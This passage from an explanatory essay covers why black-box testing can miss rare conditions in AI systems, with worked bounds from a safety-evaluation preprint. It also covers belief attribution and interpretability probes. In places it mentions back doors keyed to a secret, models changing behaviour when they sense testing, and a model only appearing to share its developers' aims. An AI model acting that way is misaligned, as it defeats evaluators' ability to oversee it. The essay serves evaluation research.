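| Message | C | C | Q | C | Q | C | C | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
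| Machine B's count | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Machine A's reply | polite | polite | polite | polite | polite | polite | polite | polite |
| Machine B's reply | polite | polite | polite | polite | polite | polite | polite | polite |

The results are identical, although three complaints in a row would have distinguished the machines. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would have given the same results but that some further experiment could tell apart from the first. After these eight messages, for example, the evaluator cannot rule out a machine that becomes rude at the ninth message, whatever that message says.

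This changes if the evaluator knows a limit on the number of states. Suppose she knows that the machine has at most four states, and she can restart it whenever she likes. The shortest route from the starting state to any other state never visits the same state twice, so it takes at most three messages. There are eight possible sequences of three messages. If she tries all eight, restarting the machine before each one, and every reply is polite, then no messages can lead to a rude state, and the machine will always behave like Machine A.

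If a system has at most *n* states and receives two kinds of message, testing it requires 2ⁿ⁻¹ sequences of *n* − 1 messages. With 21 states, that is more than a million sequences of 20 messages.

Even then, the evaluator has learned how the machine behaves, not how it is built. A machine with four states that is polite in all of them is indistinguishable from Machine A. Tests can only show that a machine has at least a certain number of states. Machine B must have at least four, because its later responses differ depending on whether it has received zero, one, two or three complaints.

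Moore also showed that, without a restart or a second copy, an experimenter may be unable to find out which state a machine started in, even when every pair of states has a test that tells them apart. A message that separates two states may send two others to the same state, and no later message can then show which of those two the machine started in. An evaluator who tests a single account with stored memory can face a similar problem, because her first request may overwrite what she wanted to examine.

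Language models have a limited number of states, but the limit does not help much, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens. Their replies also vary at random, unlike those of Moore's machines. In practice, evaluators instead assume that the system responds similarly to similar requests, so that a sample can represent the rest. This assumption is least safe when the system behaves differently under a condition that is rare in the sample.

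### A condition that is rare in testing and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how badly a random sample can mislead in that case. The *loss* of a reply measures how harmful it is, from 0 to 1, and the *deployment risk* is the average loss in ordinary use. The calculation uses four quantities:

- *m* is the number of tests, drawn at random from the test distribution.
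- ε is the share of test requests that meet the condition.
- δ is the share of requests in ordinary use that meet it.
- *L* is the loss gap, the difference in average loss between requests that meet the condition and requests that do not.

A safe system and an unsafe one could give the same replies whenever a particular condition is absent and different replies whenever it is present. An evaluator would have to estimate the deployment risk without knowing which system she is testing.

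1. Each test misses the condition with probability 1 − ε, so all *m* tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. In that event, the replies carry no information about which system produced them.
2. The unsafe system's deployment risk is higher than the safe system's by δ*L*.
3. Suppose a fair coin decides which system the evaluator gets. When every test misses, she can only guess, and half of her guesses will be wrong. She therefore picks the wrong system with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2.
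4. An estimate closer to the wrong system's risk is off by at least half of the gap, or δ*L*/2.
5. Multiplying the two gives an average error of at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The expected error averaged over the coin toss cannot exceed the larger of the two systems' expected errors, so every statistical method has an expected error at least as large as this average for at least one of the systems.

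Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tests. The condition occurs in one in a thousand test requests and in half of real requests, and the loss gap is 1. The worst-case expected error is then at least 0.125 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.11.

This figure understates the problem. Suppose the safe system has a deployment risk of 0 and the unsafe one 0.5. All 100 tests miss the condition 90 per cent of the time, and the evaluator then has no reason to give the two systems different estimates. Any shared estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 on average across the two systems, so the expected error for one of them is at least 0.226. Someone who ran no tests and answered 0.25 would be wrong by 0.25 in either case, so 100 random tests improve on that by at most a tenth.

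More tests do eventually help:

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the condition at least once | Srivastava's lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.113 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.046 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.006 |

For a 95 per cent chance of meeting the condition once, Srivastava's formula ln(1/0.05)/ε gives 2,996 tests. For 99 per cent it gives 4,606.

A test that meets the condition may still not reveal the behaviour. If the system misbehaves in only one in five of the requests that meet the condition, the evaluator needs about 15,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A single failure in thousands of tests may also look negligible, even if users would meet the same condition in half of their requests. To find out how often they would meet it, she needs information about how people use the system.

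### How far the worst case applies

In a single-author preprint, Srivastava deliberately constructs the worst case and states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The result for random tests follows from a short, standard argument that a reader can check, but other parts need more caution. For example, an extension to systems whose replies differ only partly under the condition assumes a difference of at least *c*, while its proof requires at most *c*.

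The most important assumption in practice is that the evaluator draws her tests at random. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that is rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. An evaluator who thinks of snow can run half of her 100 tests in it, then calculate the risk for this driver by weighting the results in snow and on clear roads by how often the driver meets each. The same method works for Srivastava's other example, users who write in toxic language that the test set hardly contains, but it is difficult to think of such conditions in advance.

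Srivastava also proves a bound for evaluators who choose each test in light of earlier results. The proof uses conditions scattered at random among the possible inputs, so no strategy finds them more often than chance. But ordinary users would meet such a condition just as rarely on average, which shrinks the bound to (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 0.0002 in the example. To make a condition common in use but practically impossible to find by testing, Srivastava has to assume a secret, such as a cryptographic key that the deployment environment holds and the evaluator does not. A developer could build such a back door on purpose, but an ordinary condition such as snow involves no secret.

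The most direct remedy is to test the model on real requests. If the evaluator could draw her tests from ordinary use, half of them would meet the condition, and she would have a 97 per cent chance of encountering it at least once in five tests. With about 740 scored replies, she could estimate the deployment risk to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the hidden condition was, provided that use did not change afterwards.

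Outside evaluators rarely have such data. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a 2026 report in which NIST found that monitoring after deployment was still underdeveloped, although tests before release had become more sophisticated. Systems may also change their behaviour in response to signs that they are being tested, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

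### Describing a system as if it had aims or beliefs

Some researchers describe the aims or beliefs that would best account for a model's replies, but avoid claims about internal causes. *AI Behavioral Science* compares this with revealed-preference analysis, in which economists infer what people prefer from what they choose without claiming to describe how they decide.

Suppose a model has to divide money between itself and a partner. It chooses $6 each over $10 for itself and nothing for the partner. It also chooses $9 for itself and $1 for the partner over $6 and $4. Both choices fit a rule in which each dollar for the partner is worth between two thirds of a dollar and a full dollar to the model. The rule predicts that the model will choose $6 for itself and $8 for the partner over $9 and $3. The evaluator can test this prediction, which may hold even if nothing inside the model corresponds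 to the value the rule assigns to a partner's dollar.

An objective inferred from a model's behaviour depends on the situations and prompts the evaluator used. A weight in that objective estimated from games about money may not predict the model's medical advice. The objective may also describe only one of the model's behavioural profiles. *AI Behavioral Science* leaves open whether such objectives are more or less stable in AI systems than in people.

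Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, examined the idea on a larger scale. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, ordinary decisions and bets at stated odds. They then tested whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16.

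For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their statistical model is

ln[*p*ⱼ/(1 − *p*ⱼ)] = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

where *p*ⱼ is the probability of a "yes". If *a* and *b* were both 2 for the decision to test a patient's kidneys (invented figures), the model would order the test in 8 per cent of cases at a belief of 0.1 and in 88 per cent at a belief of 0.5.

Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from one group of answers, such as the stated probabilities, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate for a way of framing decisions, or an area, that the researchers had left out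 when fitting the statistical model. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions.

This is good evidence that a belief is a useful summary in these settings, but it does not show that the model stores one number and uses it to answer all 16 requests about a patient. Those requests all contained the same medical information, so 16 separate calculations that each estimated the risk well would also have agreed. Smolin and Wilder set aside the question of what a belief is, and their method covers only uncertain questions with two possible answers. They also found that inferred beliefs changed while a model reasoned, so it may make more sense to attribute a belief to one conversation than to the model as a whole.

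Philosophers disagree about whether behavioural evidence leaves anything out. Smolin and Wilder describe an "interpretationist" school, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) describes a similar black-box strategy, which treats robust observations of behaviour as sufficient grounds for attributing mental states. It contrasts this strategy with research into a model's inner mechanisms, which assumes that researchers can uncover those mechanisms.

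An evaluator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the two approaches answer different questions. A hospital that wants to know how an assistant will respond to its usual patients can use an as-if description and check its predictions. Using the description to predict behaviour in conditions unlike those tested is risky. After the eight messages above, Machine B fits the description "aims to be polite" perfectly.

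### Why asking the model is not enough

In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that were asked about their own tendencies predicted their measured behaviour poorly. When a model had only a description of the situation, the correlation between the rate it gave for itself and the measured rate was 0.04. Showing it its own past results raised the correlation to 0.19, and showing it the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Even a correlation of 0.24 would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation. The paper concludes that models have a general theory of how AI systems behave but no specific knowledge of themselves.

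Answers to questions about internal activity are even harder to interpret. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether small open-weight models could report changes made to their internal activity. The paper cautions that a verbal report is itself behaviour and does not prove that the model has special access to its own workings. The negative results do not rule out such access either, because the tests covered few kinds of intervention and no model larger than 15 billion parameters.

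### What internal access adds

Someone with a diagram of Machine B could find the rude state at once, without sending a message. A neural network's internals are harder to read than such a diagram, but white-box access to them allows experiments that are impossible from outside. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour.

Suppose an open-weight model also shows the 20-point difference in the essay test. A researcher could investigate the cause in three steps:

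1. She records the model's activations for both versions of each essay and trains a *probe*, a small classifier, to tell from the activations which version the model received.
2. She runs the "my essay" version again but replaces the activity that the probe relies on with the corresponding activity from the "stranger" version.
3. As a control, she makes a change of the same size to unrelated activity.

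A successful probe would prove little, because the two versions contain different words and their activations would almost certainly differ. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly urge caution about such findings, since a model may never use information that its network contains. The second step tests whether the model uses it. If the replacement lowers the rate of favourable verdicts from 41 per cent to about 21 and the control leaves it unchanged, the researcher has causal evidence that no number of outside tests could provide. Dokme and Heck used the same kind of control when they blocked unrelated passages.

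Some uncertainty would remain. If the rate fell only to 33 per cent, other activity must also contribute to it. The intervention might have damaged the model's general ability to judge essays, a risk that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* raises about its own experiments. "The model represents the user as the author" is also the researcher's label for a pattern of numbers that might instead represent "this person may be upset". That would raise verdicts for a different reason and predict different behaviour elsewhere.

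Internal access can also help with rare conditions, though less than it may appear. If a probe can recognise a condition, a provider can run it on real requests and estimate how often the condition occurs. Let α₁ be the share of requests meeting the condition that the probe flags, and α₀ the share of other requests that it correctly leaves alone. If it flags a share *q* of all requests, Srivastava estimates the true share as

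*p* = [*q* − (1 − α₀)] / (α₀ + α₁ − 1)

If a probe is right 90 per cent of the time, both when the condition is present and when it is absent, and it flags 18 per cent of requests, the implied true share is 10 per cent. Srivastava's method for estimating this share is sound, but the preprint's formula for the average loss when the condition is present does not hold in general. If the true share is 10 per cent, and the loss is 1 with the condition and 0 without it, the formula gives about 0.56 instead of 1. The preprint's figure for how many samples a probe needs depends on that formula, so evaluators should not rely on that figure.

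A more basic obstacle is that measuring α₀ and α₁ requires examples in which researchers already know whether the condition is present. A probe can therefore monitor a condition that researchers have identified, but it cannot by itself reveal one that nobody has thought of.

Barez and colleagues want internal evidence because they consider behavioural tests inadequate against the most sophisticated failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. But they say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable or sufficient for those failures, and they warn that a partial or mistaken understanding could create false confidence. Perrier points out that AI systems can shift internally in ways nobody observes directly, so internal findings go out of date and a researcher would have to repeat the intervention after each update.

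Most outside evaluators can run such experiments only on open-weight models. A result from one of these models can suggest what to test on a closed endpoint. It would not establish the cause of flattery there, even if both systems showed the same 20 points, because different internal states can produce the same behaviour.
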